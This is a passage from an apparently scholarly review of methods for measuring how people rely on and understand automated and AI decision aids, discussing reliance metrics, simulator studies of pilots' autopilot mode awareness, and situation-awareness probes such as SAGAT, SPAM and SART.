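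*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, covers 22 experiments that measured people's reliance on AI through their behaviour, and 20 of them asked participants for a first answer. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 measured over-reliance, meaning how often people followed wrong advice. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is another name for the acceptance rate. Eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as how often people changed to the AI's answer when they had first disagreed with it. Four of the 22 studies asked about understanding, but they had participants rate it themselves. The review excluded studies without a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so practice across the field is probably less thorough.

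Neither RAIR nor RSR counts cases in which the operator's first answer is wrong and the AI gives the same wrong answer. An operator who makes the same mistakes as her automation could therefore have excellent scores on both measures and still let through every error they share. The plain correct rejection rate does include these cases. Both measures also require people to give a first answer before the advice arrives, which is difficult when the automation acts continuously or when there is little time.

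### Following too often, or at the wrong times

An operator who follows wrong advice may be relying on the automation too much, or may be relying on it about the right amount but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance (accept right advice, reject wrong advice) does not separate these two problems. They point to several experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. Yet most of their errors came from following wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

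Their solution is to compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and interprets it perfectly. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. They then work out four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it
- the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score
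- the ideal decision-maker's score if she had to follow the AI as often as the real operator did
- the real operator's score

The reliance loss is how much the ideal decision-maker's score drops when she has to match the operator's reliance level. The discrimination loss is the remaining gap between her reduced score and the operator's. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice well.

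Suppose operators in the vehicle task first chose a vehicle by themselves, and disagreed with the Recommender on 100 missions. On 60 of these the weather was clear, and the Recommender was right 90 percent of the time. On the other 40 it was raining, and the Recommender was right 25 percent of the time. Someone who always followed the Recommender would get 64 missions right. The ideal decision-maker would follow it in clear weather and trust herself in the rain, and would get 84 right.

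Suppose Anna follows the Recommender on all the clear missions and on 20 of the rainy ones. She gets 74 right, which is the best possible score for anyone who follows it 80 times, so all of her loss is reliance loss. She loses 10 missions out of a possible gain of 20, or 0.5. Ben follows the Recommender 60 times, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but ignores the weather and gets about 53 right. His reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is about 1.6, which means he would have done better to follow the Recommender every time. Ben needs to learn how rain affects the Recommender, and telling him to trust it less would not help.

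When Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from Bansal's experiment, they found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should therefore help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, instead of adjusting how much they trust it in general.

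They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people detected fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their first answers. No display could have helped these teams do much better than the AI alone. A poor outcome score can thus result from the experimenter's choice of task, and calculating the benchmark is a way to check for this.

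Of the measures based on choices, discrimination loss probably comes closest to measuring understanding, because it shows whether people know when to follow the automation. But like any such measure, it doesn't show why people made those choices. Ben may not know about the rain, or he may not be making much effort. Guo and colleagues mention that a lack of motivation could be the cause, in which case the remedy would be better incentives.

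### Good results and good decisions

All these measures compare the operator's choices with what turned out to be right, so they can count a sensible decision as a mistake. If a sensor fails and nothing on the screen shows it, an operator who accepts the resulting advice is scored as wrong, although she had no reason to reject it. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random errors, which they can't.

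Luck matters less as the number of decisions grows, but that number is often small. In each block of the vehicle task, the Recommender was wrong 25 times. If a student rejected 73 percent of that wrong advice, her rate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to compare two displays across 64 students, but not to decide whether a particular student is safe to put in charge. An aid that is almost always right would provide far fewer errors from which to estimate the rate.

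An alternative is to score how people made the decision. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of team performance in air combat*, propose this for fighter pilots, whose results are usually measured by comparing enemy aircraft shot down with their own aircraft lost. They imagine two teams testing different tactics in a simulator. Neither team loses an aircraft or shoots one down, so their results are equal, but only one team came close to several kills and kept a safe distance from the enemy. Also, only one team followed its assigned tactics, so it makes no sense to compare the tactics.

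Mansikka and colleagues therefore suggest recording how far each attack progressed, from finding the enemy to assessing the result, and how well the team prevented the enemy from doing the same. They also suggest scoring whether the pilots followed procedure, which Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) call normative performance in *Normative Performance Measurement in Simulated Air Combat*. After the mission, an instructor checks the cockpit recordings against the rules of the chosen tactic, such as a required airspeed at missile launch. The simplest version gives one point for each rule the pilot followed. A finer version separates errors that affected the tactic from those that did not.

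A score for following procedure depends less on luck than a score for results, and it can reveal bad habits before they cause a loss. But someone must first write down what counts as a good decision, and the procedure may not suit the situation. A pilot who breaks a rule for a good reason loses points. Operators can also get full marks without knowing what a rule is for, like the convoy operator who rejects every new route in fog.

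Mansikka and colleagues don't think results and procedure are enough, even together. Pilots can understand the situation well and still choose a poor tactic, or choose a good one and carry it out badly. The researchers therefore want to measure separately how accurate the pilots' picture of the situation was and how much mental effort the pilots needed. They expect that if two teams have the same results, the one with the more accurate picture will cope better when the task becomes harder. This prediction comes from their model of air combat, and the paper doesn't test it.

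## The argument that outcomes are enough

Someone who sees no need to measure a team's picture of the situation has an easy answer to Mansikka and colleagues: make the task harder and see which team does better. The answer relies on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding matters in studies of operators because it leads to correct action.
2. Any understanding that affects action will show in outcomes, and in how often operators accept right and wrong advice, as long as the test is representative of the real work.
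3. Direct tests of understanding cost time and money, interfere with the task and give uncertain results.
4. A separate test of understanding therefore adds cost without adding information about anything that matters.

The argument is most persuasive when we consider how a tester would use the answers. Suppose an operator in the vehicle task answers the probes well but accepts a lot of wrong advice. Nobody would put her in charge because of her answers. If another operator answers badly but reliably rejects wrong advice, the tester has little reason to fail him. The tester goes by the operator's choices whether or not the answers agree with them, and so could have skipped the probes.

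This reasoning assumes that the tester already knows how well both operators perform. If she has seen each of them respond to only three or four wrong recommendations, the probes might help her predict how they will handle the next hundred, even if she cares only about their choices. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2.

### Testable responses

The method that best suits this argument comes from aviation. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson described it in a paper in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). During a simulated flight, the experimenter introduces an event that requires a definite action from any pilot who is aware of it. If the pilot takes the action, the experimenter infers that the pilot was aware of the event, without asking. The researchers called such actions "testable responses".

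Each event must have a single clear response, which is easier to arrange with professionals because their operating procedures often dictate one. Together, the events should cover the situations the system has to handle. They also have to be believable, so an experimenter can't stage a near-collision every ten minutes. Pritchett and colleagues advised recording weak, late and mistaken responses as well as the expected one.

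Every participant should also face the same event, but a staged collision may never happen if a pilot flies more slowly than the experimenter expected. The MIT group wrote software that adjusts the other aircraft's course and timing to fit the participant's.

Pritchett and colleagues thought that the final decision about a system should depend on whether its users will act correctly. Testable responses measure this directly, while a researcher who knows only what pilots know has to guess what they would do. That guess may be wrong if pilots don't trust their information enough to act on it, or if they feel bound by procedure. Asking pilots doesn't settle the question either, because in a simulator study of autopilot modes, what they did under time pressure often differed from what they later said they would do.

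### A planted error in the autopilot mode

That study was Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995). Its planted event resembled the suspected cause of an Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992. A320 pilots use the same knob to set a descent as an angle or as a rate, and a push-button switches between the two modes. The original display showed both a descent of 3.2 degrees and a descent of 3,200 feet per minute as "−32". At a typical approach speed, a 3.2-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends to set that angle but is in the rate mode descends about four times too fast.

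Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator. The experimenters told them that the study concerned a head-up display, a glass panel that shows flight data in front of the outside view, and would measure when they took manual control. The pilots called out their autopilot settings, and an experimenter playing the co-pilot entered them. After three normal approaches, the experimenter selected the descent-rate mode instead of the descent-angle mode. The right response was to stop the descent, either by having the mode corrected or by taking manual control.

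| What the pilot did | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed at once and had the mode corrected | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet, some 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Did nothing before the simulated aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

Ten of the 12 pilots acted too late or not at all. If they had been typical users of these displays, an official could have refused approval without asking them anything. But none of them had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, so trained crews might do better. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of pilots who would act in time runs from 2 to 48 percent.

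A designer who wants to improve the displays needs to know more than the outcome. Johnson and Pritchett interviewed the pilots afterwards and found that only the one who acted at once had recognised the wrong mode. The other seven who acted were reacting to the steep descent and meant to look for its cause later. The descent had worried all 12 pilots, including the four who hit the ground, but many hesitated because they were confused or believed that the angle they had asked for required it. Whether a pilot acted therefore didn't show whether he had noticed a problem or knew its cause. Most of the pilots knew the state of the aircraft but not what the automation was doing.

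The pilots' specific actions give some evidence of what they understood. The one who recognised the mode asked for a different correction from everyone else. Some of the others asked for a slightly shallower angle, which made sense only if they thought the autopilot was still following an angle. But a pilot who recognised the mode only at 500 feet above the ground would have had to take manual control, as would a pilot who had no idea of the cause, and their actions would have looked the same.

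The interviews had gaps too. Six pilots took control at about the height where a radar altimeter reading appeared on the head-up display, but only one pilot mentioned that reading as a cue.

### Noticing without acting

Another set of planted events shows the difference between noticing and acting more clearly. *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) examines what airline crews learn by overhearing radio exchanges between controllers and other aircraft. Seven crews flew a simulator while the experimenters played scripted exchanges. In one event, the crew was about to land and could hear that the aircraft ahead would not clear the runway in time. All seven crews were aware of this, but none acted on it. In another, the crew was lined up for take-off while an aircraft crossed the runway. None of the six crews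 with a recorded result noticed.

A researcher who counted only actions would score both events as zero. Hansman and colleagues could tell them apart because they also used audio and video recordings and observers' notes. They suspected that crews who knew about the aircraft ahead were reluctant to assume a controller had made a mistake. These crews might need a second source to confirm what they had heard, or training in when to act on it. The crews waiting to take off needed something to draw their attention to the crossing aircraft.

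The same results also count against relying on a knowledge test. Crews who knew about the occupied runway would have passed one, and the tester might have concluded that they were safe. Pritchett and colleagues made this criticism themselves, but they called performance and knowledge tests "complementary" and did not propose dropping either. A supporter of the outcome-only argument could add that Hansman and colleagues identified the aware crews from behaviour, without stopping the simulation to question them. That is a good reason to record behaviour beyond the final action. Doing so works best with two-person crews, who talk to each other as part of the job, and much less well with an operator who sits alone and clicks on Plan A.

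### The doubt about mental models

Premise 3 owes much to an older doubt about whether researchers can find out what a person's mental model is. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed the methods for doing this and found weaknesses in all of them. People who think aloud while they work reveal what they are thinking about, but little about how they think. Those who think in pictures may distort them when putting them into words. Air traffic controllers struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic, and process control operators explained their work in ways that didn't match what they did.

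Researchers can avoid these problems by working backwards from performance. They assume the operator has a certain mental model, calculate how she would then perform, and compare the result with how she did perform. But a good match doesn't show that the assumption was right, because there are endless imperfect mental models to choose from. Rouse and Morris also pointed out that people may have a good mental model and feed it the wrong information. For example, displays that predict where a vehicle is heading improve people's control of it. Better control alone doesn't show whether the display is making up for a poor mental model or helping people who understand the vehicle well but can't judge its acceleration by eye.

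Questioning can also change what people believe. Rouse and Morris conjectured that, as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more thoroughly a researcher establishes someone's current mental model, the more she disturbs how it develops. An operator in the vehicle task who has to say whether the Recommender included the rain will probably look for the rain symbol on the next mission.

Their review also gives reason for caution about judging operators by a written exam. In studies of process control, electronic troubleshooting and mathematical problem solving, people who had learned more theory generally did no better at the task, and sometimes did worse. One group of troubleshooters knew the most theory and performed worst immediately after training, but three years later the reverse was true. However, these exams covered the principles behind the equipment. The findings are weaker evidence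 against asking an operator which mode the autopilot is currently in, because that question is much closer to the operator's job.

Rouse and Morris concluded that "truth may not be necessary" and that researchers should aim for results that help with design and training. They also thought that inferring mental models from behaviour works best when people have little choice about what to do, because they then have to adapt to the task. This helps explain why Pritchett and colleagues wanted events with only one right response. Such events may become harder to find, because automation tends to take over routine work and leave operators with tasks that require judgement.

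### Who defends the argument

Neither the MIT engineers nor Rouse and Morris defended the whole argument. Rouse and Morris still considered mental models an important subject. Dekker and Hollnagel came closer in their 2004 paper, but they mainly criticized broad labels such as complacency, not specific questions about what an operator knows.

At the 1995 conference, Charles Billings called situation awareness an abstraction and doubted that anyone could measure it. But he also warned against inferring it from results, because so much comes between knowing something and performing well. Endsley's more practical objection was that operators can make up for a poor display by trying harder, so two designs may get the same score in a short simulation even though one is easier to understand.

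Michael Vidulich of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base worried that a single planted event covers too little of the job. His laboratory was developing a much broader method, the Global Implicit Measure. Several times a second during a simulated air battle, a computer would check whether the pilot was doing what the situation required, such as having the correct target selected, and score each item as 1 or 0. The average would show how often the pilot's actions fitted the situation. But pilots who followed the rules without knowing the reasons for them would still get full marks.

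Many researchers score people's choices without testing their understanding, but they usually don't claim that such a test would be redundant. Tatasciore and colleagues, for instance, expected that designs that improve people's understanding of automation would help them use it well, but did not test that understanding. Researchers can learn a good deal from outcomes in such studies, but they can't tell what a test of understanding would have added.

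### Reasons to want understanding besides correct action

Contrary to premise 1, there are reasons to want understanding besides the actions it leads to. An operator who approves a recommendation may have to justify it at an inquiry, and experienced operators teach new ones. People who want to contest a decision need someone to tell them what it was based on, and engineers rely on operators' reports to find faults.

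A supporter of the outcome-only argument can reply that each of these is another outcome to score. A researcher could measure how well the new operators perform after training, how many wrong and right decisions people overturn, or how soon the engineers find the fault. In the vehicle task, the explanation "it left out the rain" would probably help the engineers more than "Plan A looked wrong".

For teaching, this is a strong reply. An operator may understand the automation perfectly but explain it badly, and only the trainees' performance would reveal that. But such outcomes take long to collect, and they also depend on the trainee's talent, the appeal panel or the engineer. Someone choosing between two displays next month won't have them in time. A few probe questions could then be a practical substitute, if the answers predict the later outcome.

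Accountability is harder to fit into the reply. If an inquiry asks an operator why she accepted a recommendation, it can judge her answer only by comparing it with what the automation did and what she could see at the time. Her answer may count as an outcome, but scoring it tests her understanding. A supporter who saves premise 1 by counting such answers as outcomes must therefore give up the claim that a test of understanding is redundant.

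One could reply that accountability just means answering for the result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) partly takes this view in its design for tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. Examiners mark the finished work no matter how much of it the AI wrote, because the candidate is accountable for it. But the framework separately tests candidates' own understanding with the AI switched off. It distinguishes what people can do with a technology from the technology's effect on what they can do by themselves. Someone who thinks outcomes are enough could accept this second test too, as long as it scores performance. If operators may have to take over from the automation, their performance without it is an outcome that matters.

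### What a representative test needs

Premise 2 holds only if the test is representative of the real work. To be representative, the test must include enough automation errors, and these must resemble the errors operators will meet in service. The experimenter must also know the right answer, and the system must stay the same after the test.

The number of errors matters because operators who blindly accept a good aid's recommendations get good results. Peh and colleagues give a formula for how much this reduces the information a test provides. If c is the success rate of a candidate who hands in the AI's answer, and P is the probability that the candidate being tested succeeds, the possibility of copying multiplies the information a question provides about the candidate by 1 − c/P. In the vehicle task, accepting every recommendation gives a c of 0.75, and students with the high-transparency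 display sent the right vehicle on 86.5 percent of missions. If the same formula applies, the multiplier is 1 − 0.75/0.865, or about 0.13, so the average mission provides about an eighth of the information about the student that it would if blind acceptance always failed.

Blind acceptance always fails when the advice is wrong, so experimenters should score those missions separately and include plenty of them. With an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 missions, they would need about 25,000 missions to collect 25 errors. At 25 seconds each, that is more than 170 hours per operator. Experimenters can plant errors to save time, but participants who have seen one will watch for more. Johnson and Pritchett got only one observation from each pilot.

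Planted errors may also differ from the errors that occur in service. Students who learn to compare the Recommender's symbols with the map are well prepared for a missing condition, but not for a map that is out of date. Some of Johnson and Pritchett's pilots relied on a rule of thumb that the descent rate should be about five times the ground speed. With this rule, pilots can notice a wrong mode that causes a steep dive, but not one that leaves the descent rate normal. The working conditions have to be realistic too, because crews in the study of overheard radio messages were least aware of events that occurred when they were busy.

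Scoring is straightforward in the vehicle task, but harder when a crew hears that the runway may be occupied and radios the controller to check before breaking off the landing. The crew has noticed the problem and done something sensible, but may be losing time it needs. Experts may disagree about whether to score this as a success.

Finally, an operator's score applies to the version of the automation she used. If an update changes when the automation fails, she may start accepting wrong advice even though her ability hasn't changed. Peh and colleagues therefore want examiners to remeasure the AI's unaided success rate whenever the model changes. Tests of understanding also go out of date, since a correct answer about the old version may be wrong about the new one. But an operator who knows why the automation fails can adapt when engineers tell her what they changed, as the convoy operator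 could if she knew the reason for her rule about fog.

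## How understanding is measured and how far the measures can be trusted

Premise 3 of the outcome-only argument was that direct tests of understanding take time and money, interfere with the task and give uncertain results. How true that is depends heavily on the test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (*Human Factors*, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews, covering at least 477 studies, and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. The tools are questions with checkable answers, operators' ratings of themselves, ratings by observers, and physiological measures such as eye tracking. For most of the tools, the review found little evidence on whether they work. Questions with checkable answers had the most evidence, nearly all of it about two techniques, SAGAT and SPAM.

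### Freezing the task

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. Most of the work comes before anyone sits down at a simulator. The tester interviews experienced operators and lists their goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, consider this analysis crucial for military tests, but warn that it takes a lot of time and effort. The tester then writes questions at Endsley's three levels. For the vehicle task, they might look like this:

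| Level | About the surroundings | About the Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which conditions lie on Plan A's route? | Which vehicle did the Recommender choose as Plan A? |
| 2. Comprehension | Which condition slows Plan A the most? | Has the Recommender left out a condition that matters? |
| 3. Projection | Which vehicle would reach the search area first? | If the rain on Plan A's route cleared, would the Recommender change its advice? |

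At a random moment the simulation stops and the screens go blank. The operator answers questions from memory, the tester compares her answers with what was true when the simulation stopped, and the task resumes. The guidelines collected in *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommend three to five practice trials and no freeze in the first three minutes. After that, freezes should come three to six minutes apart, last no more than two minutes, and include 10 to 15 questions each. The tester should score each level of situation awareness separately, without adding the scores together. If every mission took the full 25 seconds, a block of 100 missions would have room for roughly 7 to 13 freezes.

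Blanking the screens is the most debatable part of SAGAT. An operator in the vehicle task never has to remember the rain, because it is on the map in front of her. She may notice it, take it into account, forget it, and then fail the question. If SAGAT were mainly a memory test, people with better working memory should score higher, but Endsley found no such relationship when she combined the studies that had looked for one. This is fairly good evidence that SAGAT doesn't mainly test memory, though an operator can still fail a question about something she understood and then forgot.

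The technique also suits some tasks better than others. Very little changes during a 25-second mission, so it is hard to write good questions about what will happen next. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, in which 20 students planned an imaginary military operation on a university campus. The students averaged about 11 out of 24 points on the SAGAT questions. Nobody got more than one point on the level 3 questions, so these barely distinguished the students from one another.

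### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness without freezing the task. Durso and colleagues developed it for air traffic controllers, who answer a telephone when they have a moment and hear a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher, while their displays stay on. The time a controller takes to pick up the telephone indicates workload, and the time she then takes to answer correctly indicates awareness. The method therefore gives credit to a controller who doesn't remember a fact but knows exactly where to find it.

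Two operators in the vehicle task might hear the question "Has the Recommender left out a condition that matters?" One has already noticed the missing rain symbol and answers in two seconds. The other compares the chart with the map and gives the same answer after seven. SPAM correctly ranks the first operator higher, but the question has alerted the second to an error she might otherwise have missed, so her decision on that mission is no longer worth scoring. Answering also took more than a quarter of her 25 seconds.

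The tester could wait to question the operator until she has chosen a vehicle, as Gegoff and colleagues did with their "Accurate" and "Inaccurate" buttons in the 2025 experiment. The question then can't influence her choice, but it measures what she knows after deciding, which may be more than she knew before.

Endsley also points out that operators can put a question off until they are less busy, so SPAM tends to sample calm moments, when awareness is probably at its best. In some studies SPAM scores also correlated with workload, so a slow answer may come from an operator who understands the situation but has too much to do.

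### Rating one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, is much cheaper than either. After the task, operators rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three of these concern the demand on their attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how alert they were and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The other three concern understanding: how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was. The tester adds up each group and calculates:

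SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

The same form can be used for any task, which helps explain its popularity. But the answers can't be marked right or wrong, because even the items on understanding don't test facts about the task, such as whether it was raining on Plan A's route.

Workload affects the score because the formula subtracts demand and adds supply. Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 14 for understanding, 10 for demand and 20 for supply, which gives her a score of 24. If the missions become more complicated and her demand rating rises to 16, her score falls to 18, although she rates her understanding the same. If she then reports concentrating harder, her supply rating rises and so does her score.

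Self-ratings partly reflect confidence, because people can only rate what they are aware of. An operator who never noticed that the rain symbol was missing has no reason to lower her rating. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when things have gone well. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly, so a rating at the end would partly have reflected their scores. A researcher who already has those scores would learn little from such a rating.

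The evidence fits this explanation. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a few studies found moderate correlations between SART and probes, but most found no significant correlation. SART does correlate with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. One study asked people true-or-false questions and how sure they were of each answer. Those with higher SART scores were more confident but got fewer answers right.

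Salmon and colleagues also gave their 20 students SART and an interview about their decisions, and found no significant correlation between any two of the three measures. With so few students, only a correlation above about .45 would have been significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Their paper describes an earlier result that is harder to dismiss. In a comparison by Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein, air traffic controllers who did better on SAGAT's level 2 and 3 questions tended to give lower SART ratings for their understanding.

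SART's tracking of workload is a problem because workload can be a poor guide to awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, with people who operated uninhabited vehicles on a simulated space station inspection. They measured workload by ratings and by performance on a second task. On average, situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose, but for half of the participants it correlated with only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30 percent with neither.

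The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion about transparency. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants checked an agent's plans for a helicopter working with drones. Participants whose displays had extra symbols for the agent's reasoning, its predicted outcomes and the uncertainty of those outcomes did better on SAGAT, but SART scores did not differ. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

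Premise 3 is therefore right about self-ratings, but for only one of its three reasons. Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the operator's work, but they are poor evidence of what the operator knows. They are more useful alongside probes, because an operator who is wrong but confident is less likely to check again than one who is wrong and unsure.

### What the figures for SAGAT and SPAM mean

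The main evidence that probes work comes from a meta-analysis that Endsley published in 2021, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* gives its results. Endsley collected studies in which the experimenters had changed something that ought to affect situation awareness, such as the display or the amount of automation, or had compared experts with novices. She then counted how often the measure detected the expected difference:

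| Measure | Studies that detected the expected difference |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| SPAM | 64% |

Endsley used "as intended" to mean that the experimenters froze the scenario, analysed the answers by level or by question, and had enough participants. If people's answers were just noise, only about 5 percent of studies would find a significant difference on a single test. So the strongest version of premise 3, that probes reveal nothing, is wrong.

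But detecting an expected difference is weak evidence that a measure is valid, because a measure can detect the difference without measuring understanding. In the vehicle task, students decided faster with the more transparent display. A researcher who expected transparency to improve understanding could count decision time as a measure that detected the difference, even though it is not a test of understanding. Attention, effort and workload often change along with the display, so a measure of any of them could also get a high percentage.

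The questions may also fit the display too closely. If designers add a rain symbol and the tester asks about rain, higher scores show that people read the symbol, but not that they understand the Recommender any better.

Endsley's percentages also resemble a hit rate without a correct rejection rate, because they measure how often SAGAT found a difference where the experimenters expected one, but not how often it would find one where there was none. False positives become more likely when a study analyses many questions separately. If two displays are equally good, testing 12 unrelated questions at the usual 5 percent level gives a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. With three levels, the chance is 14 percent. Part of the improvement from 85.5 to 94 percent could come from such false positives, depending on how Endsley counted mixed results. Another part probably comes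 from requiring enough participants, which makes any real difference easier to detect.

Endsley invented SAGAT, and the validity evidence for it in the meta-review comes from two reviews she wrote. The reviewers mention this as a possible concern but add that she drew on more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which makes it less serious. SAGAT also has some support from researchers who disagree with her about theory. Salmon and Stanton favour the distributed view of situation awareness, yet when Salmon and colleagues compared SAGAT with SART and interviews, they concluded that SAGAT was the most accurate measure, because only its scores correlated with task performance. The 87 studies pooled in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) likewise show a moderate link between awareness and performance.

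A stricter test of the probes would change how visible one fact is and check that only the answers about that fact change. For example, experimenters could make the rain symbol very faint for half of the participants. If the probes work, those participants should do worse on questions about rain and equally well on questions about how the Recommender weighted fuel. Differences in general effort or workload couldn't easily produce that pattern.

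### Whether the questions disturb the task

Endsley also looked at studies that had checked for side effects. Six of 15 SPAM studies found that the questions harmed performance or increased workload, and none of 11 SAGAT studies did. If the two techniques were equally intrusive, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. A SPAM question comes by telephone and competes with the task, whereas SAGAT freezes the simulation, so the operator has nothing else to do while answering.

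Eleven studies are too few to rule out occasional harm from SAGAT. Even if it harmed performance in a tenth of all studies, 11 in a row without harm would not be very surprising. Other findings suggest that SAGAT can interfere with the task. In a construction study, SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT, and participants in some experiments complained about the freezes. When researchers varied pausing and blanking separately, both affected awareness and workload. Blanking the displays worsened answers about particular aircraft more than it worsened answers about the general situation.

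These studies mostly measured performance and workload, so they don't settle Sarter and Woods's older worry that a question can bring to mind something the operator was not thinking about, or suggest to her that it is important. The vehicle task would be a good way to test this. Half of the students could get freezes with questions about missing conditions, and the other half equally long freezes with questions about something irrelevant. If the first group then rejected more wrong advice, the questions would have taught them what to look for.

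Until someone shows otherwise, it is sensible to assume that participants learn something from probes about the automation's errors. A researcher can allow for this by leaving some participants unprobed and taking outcome scores from them. This requires extra participants, but it lets researchers use probes in a simulator despite the interference.

Outside the simulator, premise 3 is much stronger. Nobody can blank an airline pilot's instruments during a landing. Green and colleagues similarly say that questions would interrupt the mission and could be dangerous in the US military's operational tests, in which troops try out a system under realistic conditions before it enters general use. Testers mostly use surveys instead, which Green and colleagues consider inadequate for systems meant to improve awareness. They propose adding short separate exercises, in a simulator or in the field, where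 testers can pause the action and know what is actually happening.

### How reliable a score is

A test can be valid on average and still be too erratic to use on one person. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often want at least .70. There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study of nursing students in which alpha ranged from .373 to .723, and one of the 14 reviews found only two other studies with any evidence, which was positive but of low quality. The reviewers found no evidence on the reliability of SPAM.

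If we take alpha as an estimate of reliability, .373 means that about 63 percent of the variance in people's total scores is noise, and .723 means that about 28 percent is. A reliability of .723 is barely adequate. At .373, many people would change places in the ranking if they took the test again.

A low alpha doesn't always mean the questions are faulty. An operator can know about the rain without knowing how much weight fuel has, so the two answers need not correlate. Alpha matters when a tester adds up the answers and treats the total as one quantity, which is another reason to score levels or questions separately.

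Separate scores are less precise because each rests on fewer answers. Ten freezes with ten questions each produce 100 answers per operator. If she gets 73 percent right, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, assuming the answers are independent, which they aren't quite, because the questions in one freeze all concern the same mission. That is better than the 17 points for her correct rejection rate, which rested on only 25 wrong recommendations. But only ten of the 100 answers show whether she notices missing conditions, so the margin for that score is about 28 points.

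As with correct rejection rates, this is a bigger problem for certifying one operator than for comparing two displays. But it is easier to add questions than wrong recommendations, because a tester can ask about missing conditions on any mission, even one where the omission doesn't change the recommendation. An operator can make a correct rejection only when the Recommender is wrong.

### Tests used with AI aids

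Researchers who study AI decision aids are often more interested in what people have learned about the aid than in the surroundings. They commonly test this by showing people new cases and having them predict what the AI will do. The test is easy to score, and researchers can give it at the end of the session, when it won't interfere with anything.

People can predict a good aid's recommendations by solving the problem themselves, so correct predictions, like correct answers about why the Recommender chose a vehicle, may not show that they understand it. Students working alone chose the right vehicle on 84 percent of practice missions, and the Recommender is right on 75 percent. If a student assumes that the Recommender will agree with her, and her mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, she will correctly predict 67 percent of its recommendations (0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25) without knowing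 anything about it. She will predict only 16 percent on the missions where it is wrong, so the researcher should score those missions separately. A student who does much better than 50 percent on them has learned something about how the Recommender fails.

Another test is to ask the operator what change would alter the AI's output, as in the last question in the table of SAGAT probes. If the Recommender has left out the rain, its advice will stay the same when the rain clears. An operator who thinks only about the best vehicle may well say that the advice would change, while one who knows about the omission will say that it wouldn't. A guess has an even chance of being right, so the tester needs a fair number of such questions. Someone who guesses on ten questions will get eight or more right about 5 percent of the time.

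People can also be asked to find the AI's errors. Gegoff and colleagues used buttons for a simple version of this test, and a harder version could ask participants to name the missing condition. The test has to include missions with nothing wrong and offer "no error" as an answer, or people will learn to suspect everything. The tester can then calculate d′ for finding errors, just as for rejecting advice. This test is probably the closest of these to the operator's job, which also makes it the most likely to change how she does it.

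Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned early on that prediction tests can mislead, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). They had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with an AI that explained its answers in different ways. In one online experiment, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's answer. In another, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The results of the first experiment did not predict those of the second, so a designer who chose an explanation by its prediction scores might have chosen the wrong one. People's ratings of how much they trusted and liked the system did not predict their performance either.

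There are at least two plausible reasons. People have to study the explanation to predict an answer, but they may skip it when making their own decision. They can also predict an answer without considering whether it is correct. An operator might predict all the Recommender's mistakes and still accept them if she never thinks to compare its calculations with the map.

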